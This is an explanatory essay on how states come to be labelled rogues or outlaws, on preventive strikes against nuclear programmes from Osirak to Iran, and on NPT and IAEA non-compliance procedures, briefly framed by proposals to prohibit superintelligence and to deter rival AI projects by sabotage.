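# Outlaw States and Preventive Strikes: From Nuclear Newcomers to AI Projects

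## What are outlaw states and counterproliferation strikes?

An outlaw state is one that other governments treat as outside the normal protections of international society because of its conduct or its kind of regime. A counterproliferation strike is an attack meant to stop or set back a state's work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Iraq, Syria and Iran have suffered such strikes. India, Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear arsenals in the same decades without any foreign air force destroying their reactors.

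The best-known strike is also one of the hardest to reconcile with the rules. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France. Israel said it acted in self-defence. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement under which all members except five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire the bomb, and international inspectors were checking the reactor. Israel had never joined the treaty, and those inspectors did not check its own reactor at Dimona.

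The question has come back because some researchers and campaigners want governments to prohibit anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. There is also a proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), for states to threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. If building superintelligence made a state an outlaw, a smaller state with an AI project could face a preventive strike, as Iraq did in 1981, while the leading AI powers continued their own projects.

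### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. A few kilograms of plutonium are enough, or a few tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. *The New Calculus of Pre-emption* (Litwak, 2002) described getting this material as the main technological obstacle for a would-be nuclear state. Litwak, who had worked on non-proliferation for the US National Security Council, gave Iraq as an example. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors found that Iraq already had a workable bomb design and had spent some $10 billion on plants to make highly enriched uranium.

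The uranium route works by enrichment. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, and only about 7 atoms in every 1,000 are uranium-235, the kind that readily splits. An enrichment plant turns uranium into a gas and spins it in centrifuges, which gradually separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. A typical power reactor needs fuel with about 4 per cent uranium-235, and a bomb needs around 90 per cent, but most of the work is in reaching the first 4 per cent. To get there from 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, the plant has to remove about 825 of the unwanted atoms, leaving 7 useful ones among 175. Removing another 167 leaves 7 among 8, which is close to bomb grade. These figures ignore losses, but they show why a plant that makes reactor fuel worries neighbouring countries, since the same centrifuges can do the remaining enrichment.

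The plutonium route uses a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Operators then remove the spent fuel, and a reprocessing plant chemically separates the plutonium. North Korea had a small graphite reactor and a reprocessing facility at Yongbyon. The CIA estimated in the early 1990s that North Korea could have extracted as much as 12 kilograms of plutonium, and the fuel it planned to unload in 1994 held enough for another four or five bombs.

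Some reactors suit a weapons programme much better than others, so outsiders treat a buyer's choice as a clue to its intentions. Iraq first asked France for a 500-megawatt gas-graphite reactor, which would have produced plutonium in quantity. France refused and offered either a 70-megawatt research reactor that ran on highly enriched uranium or a more powerful light-water reactor that was harder to misuse. Iraq took the research reactor, and Litwak concluded that it wanted fissile material more than energy. This is a reasonable inference, but a country that wanted to train physicists might have made the same choice. Equipment alone seldom shows what a country intends, so judgements about a nuclear programme tend to become judgements about the government that runs it.

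### Two classes of state

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. China had tested its first bomb a little over two years before the cut-off. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state, however rich, peaceful or threatened it is.

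The treaty gives the two groups different duties. Nuclear-weapon states promise in Article I not to hand the weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear-weapon state make them. Non-nuclear-weapon states promise in Article II not to make or acquire them. In Article III they also accept safeguards, which the treaty does not require of the five nuclear-weapon states. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, Article IV gives all members an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and the treaty does not forbid members to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel under inspection. A state can therefore come quite close to building a bomb without violating the treaty.

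The other half of the bargain is Article VI, which commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and an early end to the arms race, but sets no deadline. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must also bring such negotiations to a conclusion. IPS's *Nuclear States Do Not Comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2015), an opinion article, cites that advice in its criticism of the nuclear powers. Their defenders can point out that the world's stockpile has shrunk a great deal since the 1980s, though it is still large. Nine states held 12,241 warheads in January 2025, 90 per cent of them American or Russian, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute count reported in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). New START, the treaty that limited the American and Russian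 arsenals, expired in February 2026.

Four of those nine states are outside the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so they broke no NPT promise by building bombs. The Osirak raid exposed how awkward this is, since Iraq could be accused of breaking the duties it took on by joining, while Israel had no such duties.

A member may also leave the treaty under Article X if it gives three months' notice and explains which "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026) reported that Iranian lawmakers relied on that clause when they submitted a withdrawal bill in March 2026, during American and Israeli strikes on their country. One of them complained in Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* that membership had not protected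 Iran from attacks by nuclear powers. Parliament had not settled the matter by November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

NPT members have struggled to agree even on a description of the problem. Their five-yearly review conference failed in May 2026 for the third time in a row, and Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributed the deadlock to Iran. Negotiators had spent weeks cutting the text to save it. Geo News reported that they removed a reference to Iran's "non-compliance", all mention of concern about North Korea, and a call for Washington and Moscow to start talks on a successor to New START.

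### Who checks, and who may use force

The IAEA keeps accounts of nuclear material, inspects plants, and can report a state to the UN Security Council, but it has no forces, and the only penalty it can impose is cutting off its own help. The Council decides on any further punishment. Under the UN Charter, it determines whether a threat to the peace exists (Article 39), may impose measures short of force such as trade sanctions (Article 41), and may authorise military action if it considers those measures inadequate (Article 42). Such a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and the agreement of the five permanent members, which are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states. In practice, the Council therefore cannot authorise force against any of them, or against a state that one of them chooses to shield.

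Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's territory or independence. The one exception for states acting without the Council is Article 51, which preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace. A state that uses this right must report to the Council at once. A half-built reactor is not an armed attack, so whether international law lets a state bomb one depends on how early self-defence may begin.

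### Prevention and pre-emption

A pre-emptive strike hits an enemy who is about to attack, while a preventive strike hits one who may become dangerous later. Politicians often use the two terms interchangeably. Gray (2007), in *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines*, a monograph for the US Army War College, distinguished them by who has chosen war. In pre-emption, the enemy has already decided to fight, and the defender can only try to strike first. Preventive war, which Gray also called "shooting on suspicion", is "a war of discretion" that the attacker starts because it fears what would happen if it waited.

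By this definition, nearly all strikes on nuclear programmes are preventive. Litwak classed both the Osirak raid and the American plan to bomb Yongbyon in 1994 as prevention, since neither Iraq nor North Korea was about to use a weapon. Governments prefer to call such strikes pre-emptive, probably because pre-emption is much easier to defend. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 said the country would act "preemptively" even if the time and place of the enemy's attack were uncertain, but this definition counts such action as preventive.

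"Counterproliferation" has a similar history. When the Pentagon launched its Counterproliferation Initiative in December 1993, many foreign governments took it as a warning of American strikes in the Third World. The National Security Council responded in February 1994 with a broad definition that included diplomacy, arms control, export controls and the protection of troops who might face weapons of mass destruction. European members of NATO still avoided the term because they associated it with striking first. Today the term usually means active measures against a weapons programme, including force and sabotage, as distinct from treaties and export controls.

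The classic test for how early self-defence may begin comes from a quarrel over a steamboat. In December 1837 a British force from Canada crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American vessel that was supplying rebels against British rule. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote to the British on 24 April 1841 to set out what they would have to show. A legal history of the affair, *The Merits of the Case*, divides his standard into three parts:

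- necessity, a need for self-defence that is "overwhelming, leaving no choice of means";
- proportionality, meaning that the defenders do nothing "unreasonable or excessive" given that need;
- imminence, a danger that leaves "no moment for deliberation".

Scholars still argue about whether the raid on the *Caroline* met the legal test for self-defense that was named after it. A strike on an unfinished reactor is much harder to justify under that test, because the attacker has usually deliberated for months and the feared weapon may be years away.

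Lawyers have read Article 51 in roughly three ways. The strictest reading takes the words about an armed attack literally, so a state must wait for the attack to begin. On a middle reading, the "inherent" right of 1945 included the older customary one, so a state may also act against an attack that is truly imminent, as Webster required. The loosest reading goes back to Elihu Root, another American lawyer and former secretary of state, who argued in 1914 that a state may act early enough to protect itself. Gray defended something close to Root's view and called anticipatory action "legal, or legal enough", but he conceded that the law then puts no real limit on a state's use of force.

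Supporters of preventive strikes have a serious argument against Webster's requirement that a threat be imminent. A reactor is easiest to bomb before it is fueled, since bombing it later could spread radiation over a city, and a finished weapon may deter any attack at all. On this view, a state may strike when it is about to lose its last good chance to stop the bomb. Litwak similarly described a threat as imminent if a state was about to cross an important technological threshold. But the last chance can come years before any danger does, and the state that wants to strike is the one that declares it has come. Litwak reported that critics of the 2002 doctrine feared India could use the same reasoning to bomb Pakistan's nuclear plants. The Security Council did not accept Israel's version of the argument in 1981.

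### The main cases

Litwak was struck by how few times a government had used force to stop proliferation or even seriously considered it. The United States looked at bombing China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964 and let the idea go. It planned a strike on Yongbyon in 1994, then held back because its commanders thought North Korea would very likely attack the South in reply. The main attacks that did take place since 1980 are these:

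| Year | Target | Attacker | Means | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Tuwaitha research centre, Iraq | Iran | Air strike | Part of the Iran–Iraq War; aim unclear |
| 1981 | Osirak reactor at Tuwaitha, Iraq | Israel | Air strike | Self-defence under Article 51 |
| 1984–88 | Bushehr power reactors, Iran | Iraq | At least seven air strikes | Part of the Iran–Iraq War |
| 1991 | Nuclear, chemical and biological sites, Iraq | US-led coalition | About 970 air strikes | Council mandate to drive Iraq out of Kuwait |
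| August 1998 | Al-Shifa factory, Sudan (suspected chemical weapons work) | United States | Cruise missiles | Self-defence under Article 51 |
| December 1998 | Missile plants and command sites, Iraq | United States and United Kingdom | Over 400 cruise missiles and 300 combat sorties | Iraq's failure to co-operate with UN inspectors |
| 2003 | Iraq | US-led coalition | Invasion | Iraq's breach of the Council's disarmament resolutions |
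| 2007 | Al Kibar reactor, Syria | Israel | Air strike | None at the time |
| 2025 | Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, Iran | Israel and United States | Air and missile strikes | Self-defence against an Iranian nuclear threat |
| 2026 | Natanz, among many other targets in Iran | Israel and United States | Air and missile strikes | Stopping any Iranian nuclear programme |

States have also sabotaged nuclear plants and killed scientists, usually without admitting it, so there is seldom a stated ground to record.

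Iraq, Syria and Iran had all joined the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states before they were bombed. The Security Council did not expressly authorise an attack to end a nuclear programme in any of the listed cases, and its clearest mandate among them, from 1991, concerned Kuwait. The attackers have chosen the targets themselves, and Litwak thought the United States' choice depended on perceived hostility. American governments saw Israel, India and Pakistan as a problem for the non-proliferation norm but not as a direct threat to the United States. They considered force only against states they called "rogue", a label with no standing in international law.

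## How does a state come to be called a rogue, and who escapes the name?

In the 1970s, American political scientists used the term nuclear "pariahs" for countries such as Israel, South Africa, Taiwan and South Korea, all of which sought the bomb. Saunders pointed out in *Setting Boundaries*, a study of the rogue-state debate, that all of them except South Africa were American allies with hostile neighbours. "Pariah" described their situation, and the United States had no policy of casting them out.

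American officials adopted "rogue state" in the 1990s as a policy label for governments they wanted to isolate. Their first list included none of the pariah states of the 1970s.

### From backlash states to the axis of evil

Saunders, following Litwak, traced the label "rogue state" to the State Department's list of countries that sponsored terrorism, which dates from a 1979 law. Seeking nuclear weapons did not put a country on that list. President Reagan spoke of "outlaw states" in 1985, but "rogue state" took longer to become common. Saunders found one use in the Congressional Record for 1987, the year a congressman called Iran a rogue, and 77 for 1999.

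Michael Klare, a critic of American defence policy whom Saunders cites, argued that rogue states filled what Senator Sam Nunn called a "threat blank" and so helped to justify military budgets. The timing supports his argument, since the term spread after the Pentagon had lost its main enemy, the Soviet Union. But Iraq had also just invaded Kuwait, and UN inspectors had uncovered its enrichment plants, so planners had a real example of a dangerous regional power.

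Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser, turned the idea into policy. In a September 1993 speech he called Iraq and Iran "backlash states", according to MEES's *US Categorizes Iraq And Iran As "Backlash States"* (1993), a report in an energy newsletter. The next spring, in *Confronting Backlash States*, Lake (1994) proposed that the United States contain and eventually transform five such regimes: Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. American Foreign Relations' *Post–cold War Policy*, an encyclopedia entry, summarises his grounds. These governments were often aggressive and defiant, and ties among them were growing. Small cliques ruled them by coercion, suppressed human rights and promoted radical ideologies. They could not deal constructively with outsiders, and their siege mentality had led them to seek weapons of mass destruction and missiles. Because weapons were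 only one of several grounds, a government could not expect to lose the label just by opening its reactors to inspectors.

Officials and observers disagreed about which states were rogues. A month after Lake's article appeared, Madeleine Albright, then ambassador to the UN, also named Sudan and Serbia. Klare, in *Itching for a fight*, listed Washington's five as Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria, with no mention of Cuba. The criteria varied too. American Foreign Relations gives four: pursuing weapons of mass destruction, supporting terrorism, severely abusing one's own citizens, and stridently criticising the United States. O'Sullivan (2000), in *The Dilemmas of US Policy Toward*, included opposition to Israel's existence and to peace in the Middle East, but not a government's treatment of its citizens.

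Cuba did not fit any version well. It had no programme for weapons of mass destruction, as Litwak (2008) noted, and American Foreign Relations attributes its inclusion solely to the influence of Cuban American voters and lobbyists. Including Syria and Pakistan would have been easier to justify, but Washington hoped Syria would help with the Arab–Israeli peace process and had long been close to Pakistan.

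In June 2000 the State Department replaced "rogue states" with "states of concern". Its spokesman, Richard Boucher, said that "one size fits all" was no longer appropriate. Litwak had the same complaint about the policy, according to the Wilson Center, the Washington institute where he worked. The criteria did not change with the name. Secretary of State Albright still cited support for terrorism, missile development and a wish to disrupt the international system. Officials admitted that North Korea, Libya and Iran had taken steps to meet American demands and had complained about still being called rogue states. Boucher said the change was more in description than in what the United States was doing.

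The change did not last. George W. Bush's administration went back to "rogue states" in 2001, and in January 2002 the president called Iran, Iraq and North Korea an "axis of evil". Cuba and Libya were not in the phrase. That September his National Security Strategy set out the fullest official definition. Roele, in *We Have Not Seen the Last of the Rogue State*, an article by a specialist in international law, quotes its five features. Rogue states, on this definition:

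- brutalise their people and waste national resources for their rulers' gain;
- disregard international law, threaten their neighbours and violate treaties they have joined;
- are determined to get weapons of mass destruction for use as threats or in aggression;
- sponsor terrorism around the world;
- reject basic human values and hate the United States.

Inspectors could check some of the strategy's criteria for a rogue state, but they could not certify that a government had stopped hating the United States. The strategy used Iraq and North Korea as its examples, and it also contained the administration's doctrine of pre-emption.

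The Obama administration left the term "rogue state" out of its 2010 strategy. Roele doubted that much had changed, because the administration continued to isolate Iran and North Korea and did not rule out force.

### Who draws the boundary

Many of America's allies never accepted the category. A former French ambassador wrote in 1995 that it had no equivalent in French political vocabulary. European governments traded and talked with several of the states Washington wanted to isolate. In 1996 Congress passed laws that allowed sanctions on foreign companies dealing with Cuba, Iran or Libya. This started a serious trade dispute with the European Union, and President Clinton eventually waived the penalties. In 2000 France and Russia defied the ban on flights to Iraq without waiting for the UN.

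American officials suspected the Europeans of protecting their business interests. Saunders thought this explained too little, since French and German commercial interests in Iraq were very small and both countries might have gained more by joining the 2003 invasion and sharing in the reconstruction. In her account, all states belong to an international system, but an international society is a smaller group that shares certain ideas. States can disagree about which ideas those should be, and a powerful state can promote its own as the conditions for membership. The United States could make terrorism and weapons of mass destruction the main tests even though its allies objected, but it could not make them agree on who had failed. Saunders called this limit "bounded intersubjectivity", meaning that ideas are shared only up to a point.

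### Great powers, equals and outlaws

This is hard to reconcile with the UN Charter, which bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of its members. Simpson (2004), an international lawyer, argued in *Great Powers and Outlaw States* that since the Congress of Vienna in 1814–15, the international legal order has combined sovereign equality with special rights for great powers and a lower standing for outlaw states.

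Simpson called the great powers' special rights "legalised hegemony". *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux* (Simpson, 2013) restates the definition as a situation in which a powerful elite of states has a superior status that minor powers recognise as a political fact. That status brings constitutional privileges, rights and duties, and members of the elite treat one another as rough equals. The permanent members' veto in the Security Council is the obvious example. The NPT's five nuclear-weapon states also fit the definition, since nearly all other governments have signed a treaty that recognises their position.

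States without the bomb also helped to shape the NPT. For *Law as discursive resource*, Hamidi (2019) read the transcripts of the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee, where governments negotiated the treaty in the 1960s. She found that these states did much to create the division between "nuclear" and "non-nuclear" states. They embraced the non-nuclear identity as a source of influence, and in doing so strengthened the hierarchy they objected to. The same talks produced the accusation of "nuclear apartheid", which governments outside the treaty later used to defend their own weapons programmes. Hamidi regarded the accusation as a strategic argument more than a sincere demand for equality.

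Outlaws are at the other end of Simpson's scale. "Anti-pluralism" is his term for denying some states full rights because of how they govern or behave, whereas a pluralist order would accept every kind of regime. He distinguished between criminal outlaws, which threaten other states, and illiberal outlaws, which mistreat their own people. The American definition of 2002 combined the two. *Outlaw states* (Simpson, 2004), a chapter of his book, dates a "shift to anti-pluralism" to 1999. That April, NATO leaders met in Washington to celebrate their alliance as the embodiment of democracy and human rights, while its aircraft were bombing Serbia without a Security Council mandate.

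Simpson (2016) revised part of his earlier argument in *The End of the End of History*. He had contrasted anti-pluralism with a "Charter liberalism" that defers to sovereignty, but he now thought the Charter less deferential, since it protects domestic affairs and then gives the Security Council several ways to override that protection. He also came to think that the interventions in Serbia, Iraq and Libya owed less to those regimes' illiberal character than to impatience with governments that kept ignoring Council resolutions. He was drawing on Roele's idea that the real outlaw is the incorrigible state. On this view, a government can escape outlawry by complying, at least if the powers judging it are prepared to say that it has complied.

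Roele also explained why weaker states go along with a practice that might later be used against them. If Iran is a rogue, a demand that it stop enriching uranium sets no precedent for Brazil, or for India, which has nuclear weapons. Simpson's theory also applies to preventive strikes. In his 2013 essay he suggested that the broad version of pre-emptive self-defence, which few states accept, could be seen as an attempt to extend legalised hegemony. The great powers already have a veto over the use of force, and the doctrine would allow some of them to use it without a vote.

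### How a stigma sticks, or comes off

Michal Smetana's book *Nuclear Deviance* examines why some rule-breakers fare so much worse than others. It applies a theory of stigma from the sociology of crime, where "interactionist" scholars hold that an act becomes deviant only through other people's reaction to it. A stigma is a mark of deviance that others attach to an actor, which lowers its standing and changes how they may treat it. Abdullah (2019) summarises Smetana's account in her *Book Review of "Nuclear Deviance"*. For a state to be stigmatised, it must breach an existing norm, such as the rule against new nuclear arsenals, and an audience with enough standing must label it a rogue or pariah. The state may then accept the judgement and reform, reject it and defy its accusers, or try to persuade them to take the label back.

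India got its label removed. It tested what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive in 1974 and weapons in 1998. The nuclear powers condemned the 1998 tests, and some imposed sanctions. They wanted India to disarm and join the NPT as a non-nuclear state, as South Africa had done. India instead offered restraint: a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, a minimum deterrent, and no arms race. Its foreign minister, Jaswant Singh, described the strategy as waiting for the day when Washington "would get over its huffing and puffing". That day came fairly soon, because American officials had distinguished early on between restraint and disarmament. Abdullah thought many of India's promises of restraint had since become doubtful.

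Iran tried the same approach and failed. Its leaders invoked the treaty's right to peaceful nuclear energy, the country's growing demand for electricity and a religious objection to weapons of mass destruction. Smetana treated the 2015 nuclear agreement, which limited Iran's programme in return for relief from sanctions, as a step towards normal status. The Trump administration then reimposed both the sanctions and the stigma. North Korea was mostly defiant, and Smetana described its missile programme as "a badge of honor". Donald Trump's meetings with Kim Jong-un briefly offered it a path to normal status, but North Korea wanted to be recognised as a nuclear power and the United States wanted it to disarm.

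These sequences show that a government can work on its own reputation, but not why India's efforts succeeded. Abdullah made this her main criticism. She thought strategic interests, alliances and economic weight might explain India's better treatment without any theory of stigma. She also asked why nobody stigmatised Russia or the United States over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the Cold War missile ban that each accused the other of violating before Washington withdrew in 2019.

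The dates are a further problem for the theory, which expects the breach to come before the label. Washington labelled Iran and Libya before anyone had proved a nuclear offence by either. Lake put Iran on his list eight years before its undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz became public in 2002, and Libya nearly ten years before it admitted to a nuclear weapons programme. American suspicions about both turned out to be well founded.

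### Seven newcomers compared

| State | NPT status | Nuclear weapons | American label | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Never joined | Tests in 1974 and 1998; arsenal | None | Sanctions after 1998, then acceptance |
| Israel | Never joined | Undeclared arsenal | None ("pariah" in some 1970s scholarship) | American support |
| Pakistan | Never joined | Tests in 1998; arsenal | None | Sanctions after 1998, then renewed American aid |
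| Iraq | Member | Secret programme before 1991; no bomb | Rogue, axis of evil | Sanctions, air strikes, invasion |
| Iran | Member | Enrichment; no known bomb | Rogue, axis of evil | Sanctions, the 2015 agreement, air strikes |
| Libya | Member | Secret programme until 2003; no bomb | Rogue | Sanctions, then normal relations; NATO air war in 2011 over its civil war |
| North Korea | Member until 2003 | First test in 2006; arsenal | Rogue, axis of evil | Sanctions and negotiations; no strike |

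Having the bomb did not decide who got the label. Three of the four states with arsenals escaped it, and all four rogues were on Lake's list before any of them had tested a weapon. Treaty membership fits the American list perfectly: every rogue in the table had joined the NPT, and none of the other states had. This counts against critics who call the label arbitrary. But relations with Washington fit almost as well, so these seven cases cannot show which of the two mattered more.

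Defenders of the label can point to the rogues' conduct. Iraq invaded two neighbours and used chemical weapons. Libya accepted responsibility for the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, which killed 270 people. North Korea abducted foreign citizens and threatened its neighbours with war, and Iran arms militant groups abroad. Even Litwak, a critic of the policy, agreed that except for Cuba the designation was "rooted in tangible external behavior of concern". An essay from the Hoover Institution argued that without American leadership against such regimes there would be more anarchy and extremism. A study that Saunders cites found that President Bush's mainstream opponents had independently reached the same view of the threat, even when they disliked his doctrine of pre-emption.

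Another argument is that an NPT member that secretly builds a weapon has broken a promise, taken help with civilian technology under false pretences, and endangered countries that relied on its word. India, Israel and Pakistan made no such promise. On this view, it is consistent to treat Iraq more harshly than Israel, even though Israel had the bomb and Iraq did not.

This is the best reason for the difference in treatment, but it leaves several cases unexplained. Cuba had no weapons programme and did not join the treaty until 2002, so it had no nuclear promise to break when Lake named it. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, so it was also accused of breaking its word, although it insisted that the test was peaceful. Pakistan's ties to several of the listed rogues were worse for non-proliferation than most of what Cuba ever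 did. Abdullah's review mentions Egypt, South Korea and Japan, all treaty members, as further examples of exceptional treatment. The nuclear-weapon states had also made a promise, which was to pursue disarmament.

The objection to the label is that it presents a choice about whom to excuse as a fact about the states themselves, not that the states called rogues are innocent. Litwak, in *Rogue States and U.S. Foreign Policy*, concluded that the policy was politically selective and made it harder for Washington to adapt when circumstances changed. There may be good reasons to excuse Pakistan, such as needing its help in Afghanistan, but a government that gave those reasons openly would have to defend them, and it could admit that the excuse might not last. "Rogue" suggests a permanent character. The designation of Iran made it harder for the Clinton administration to respond when the country's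 elected president, Mohammad Khatami, proposed a dialogue with the West after 1997.

### A standing reason for war

Most critics of the rogue label take the aim of non-proliferation for granted and complain that governments apply the label unfairly. Craig and Ruzicka (2013), in *The Nonproliferation Complex*, argued that the aim itself was part of the problem. By the "complex" they meant the government agencies, think tanks, campaign groups and university programmes that work to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In their account, once the great powers had made clear that they would not disarm, these bodies could either insist on both halves of the NPT bargain and lose their influence and funding, or concentrate on states that did not yet have the bomb. They chose the second, and in 1995 they supported extending the treaty indefinitely without demanding a firm commitment to disarm in return.

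One result, Craig and Ruzicka argued, is a permanent justification for war. They reasoned that because the treaty allows members to build civilian nuclear plants, a member's behaviour can always arouse suspicion, and that the great powers will always distrust some states. If everyone agrees that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons is a universal good, and that force is the last resort for achieving it, then anyone who wants a war with a distrusted state has a respectable reason for one. Craig and Ruzicka believed this was why few prominent non-proliferation experts openly opposed the invasion of Iraq, whose public justification drew on years of those experts' warnings.

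Craig and Ruzicka's opponents distinguish non-proliferation, which relies on diplomacy and inspections, from the counterproliferation that led to the war in Iraq. Craig and Ruzicka replied that the difference is one of degree, since military force remains the ultimate means of stopping a determined state. Most laws are also ultimately enforced by force, but few people would call the criminal code a standing justification for violence. The nuclear case is different because the states most likely to use force also judge when it is necessary, and the rule does not apply to their own arsenals.

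The political scientist Joseph Nye defended that inequality in 1986, arguing that unequal possession of nuclear weapons could be morally acceptable under four conditions. The weapons must serve only self-defence, their owners must take special care to reduce the risk of use, the arrangement must preserve other states' independence, and the owners must work to rely on the weapons less. He thought that either spreading the bomb more evenly or abolishing it would make nuclear war more likely. A preventive war to disarm a weaker state is hard to reconcile with the conditions on self-defence and independence. Craig and Ruzicka also doubted that the owners were meeting the fourth condition, citing the $85 billion modernisation of the American arsenal that President Obama approved not long after calling for a world without nuclear weapons.

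Their argument explains how governments justify wars better than why they start them. They conceded that powerful people in Washington and London wanted to attack Iraq for other reasons, and that few of them demanded serious action when North Korea actually got the bomb. North Korea was on every version of the American list, so the label and the non-proliferation argument were both available to justify an attack, but it also had artillery within range of Seoul.

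## Who certifies that a state has broken nuclear rules?

The IAEA's Board of Governors decides whether a state has breached its safeguards agreement. Such a decision, called a non-compliance finding, is the closest thing to a verdict, since no court tries states for breaking the NPT. The Board consists of 35 governments, represented by diplomats who act on instructions from home. Even so, a finding has a legal effect that calling a state "rogue" never had, because the agency's founding treaty obliges the Board to report the breach to the Security Council.

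### From the inspectors to the Council

Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute sets out the procedure. Goldschmidt (2009), who ran the agency's safeguards department until 2005, described the steps in *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance*. Inspectors report a breach to the director general, who passes the report to the Board. The Board decides whether the state has failed to comply, calls on it to correct the breach, and reports the case to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. Goldschmidt noted that the Board may take these three steps together or one after another.

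Inspectors gather the evidence by checking a plant's records against their own measurements, putting seals and cameras on stored material, and taking swabs that can pick up microscopic particles of uranium. In 2025 they spent more than 14,000 days in the field, and the IAEA drew conclusions about 179 states, according to *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (News, 2026). Inspectors can show that a state's declarations are false or incomplete, but seldom what it meant to do with the material it hid, and they cannot force their way into a building. A Carnegie Endowment (2013) study ranked unjustified refusals of access or sampling among the most important signs that a state might be hiding something.

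The Board decides by majority, and no member has a veto. Neither the Statute nor the standard safeguards agreement defines non-compliance, so the governments on the Board must judge how serious a failure has to be. A failure to declare could involve anything from a forgotten drum of uranium to a secret enrichment plant. The Board does not need proof of a weapons programme. Under the standard agreement, it may report a state because the agency is "not able to verify" that no material has gone to weapons. This rule is sensible when a state denies inspectors access, but it means the Board can make a finding against a state for failing to show that it has not diverted material.

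Under the Statute, the Board "shall report" a breach it has found. ABP Live's opinion article *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) stressed that this wording makes reporting mandatory, but also that the Board has in practice decided for itself how long to wait. If the state does not correct the breach, the Board may suspend its privileges as a member. It may also withdraw the agency's help, as a 2023 paper from the VCDNP, a non-proliferation institute in Vienna, explains.

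A separate provision, Article III of the IAEA Statute, requires the agency to notify the Council when its work raises questions of peace and security. The Board has sometimes used both provisions at once. A report does not commit the Council to any view of the case, and the Council may do nothing. To make demands, impose sanctions or authorise force, it must take a new decision, which any permanent member can veto.

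### Findings against six states

The VCDNP (2022) counted six cases of non-compliance, and the Board has since made a new finding against Iran, one of the six.

| State | Finding | Vote, where known (for–against–abstaining) | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | July 1991 | – | The Council, which had already ordered Iraq to disarm after the Gulf War, condemned the breach |
| Romania | June 1992 | No vote | Report for information; no Council action |
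| North Korea | April 1993 | 28–2–4 | Council appeal to stay in the NPT; no sanctions |
| North Korea | February 2003 | 31–0–2 | No Council sanctions until 2006, after missile and nuclear tests |
| Libya | March 2004 | No vote | Report for information; the Council welcomed Libya's disarmament |
| Iran | September 2005 | 22–1–12 | Report in February 2006 (27–3–5); sanctions from December 2006 |
| Syria | June 2011 | 17–6–11 | Report to the Council, which took no action |
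| Iran | June 2025 | 19–3–11 | Report in September 2026 (23–3–8); no agreement in the Council |

Romania's case involved only about 100 milligrams of plutonium, which Nicolae Ceaușescu's communist regime had secretly separated in 1985. The government that replaced it invited inspectors in and told them about the plutonium. The Board found a breach, reported it for information and took no further action. It treated Libya in much the same way, though Libya's violations were larger. Libya had bought centrifuges and a bomb design on the black market, but it had confessed in December 2003 and was handing everything over.

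The finding against Syria had the weakest support. It received seventeen votes, less than half of the Board, and Russia and China were among the six opponents. The agency had concluded that a building Israel bombed in 2007 was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. Russia replied that a building that no longer existed could hardly threaten international peace. That was a fair point about the Security Council's role, but it did little to answer whether Syria had broken its agreement.

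### Why South Korea and Egypt escaped

In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000, some of it to 77 per cent, and had separated around 0.7 grams of plutonium in the early 1980s. It had declared none of this at the time. That November the Board expressed "serious concern" through a statement by its chair, noted that the quantities were small, and passed no resolution. Egypt's case, which came up early in 2005, involved undeclared uranium and experiments at its Inshas research centre, and the Board again made no finding. Goldschmidt called the two cases "less worrying but still significant".

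The seriousness of a state's violations only partly explains whether it was found in noncompliance. Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria had each hidden substantial facilities or material, and nobody has shown that South Korea or Egypt, which received no such finding, had anything comparable. But Romania was found in noncompliance even though South Korea had separated about seven times as much plutonium and had also enriched uranium.

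South Korea and Egypt also helped the inspectors once the failures came to light. The Carnegie study found obstruction in North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria, which were then the recent non-compliance cases. Romania is again the exception, since its new government had asked for the inspection. Libya, despite its earlier obstruction, had co-operated fully by the time the Board voted. Co-operation is therefore a much better explanation of how gently the Board and the Council treated a state after a finding than of which states received a finding.

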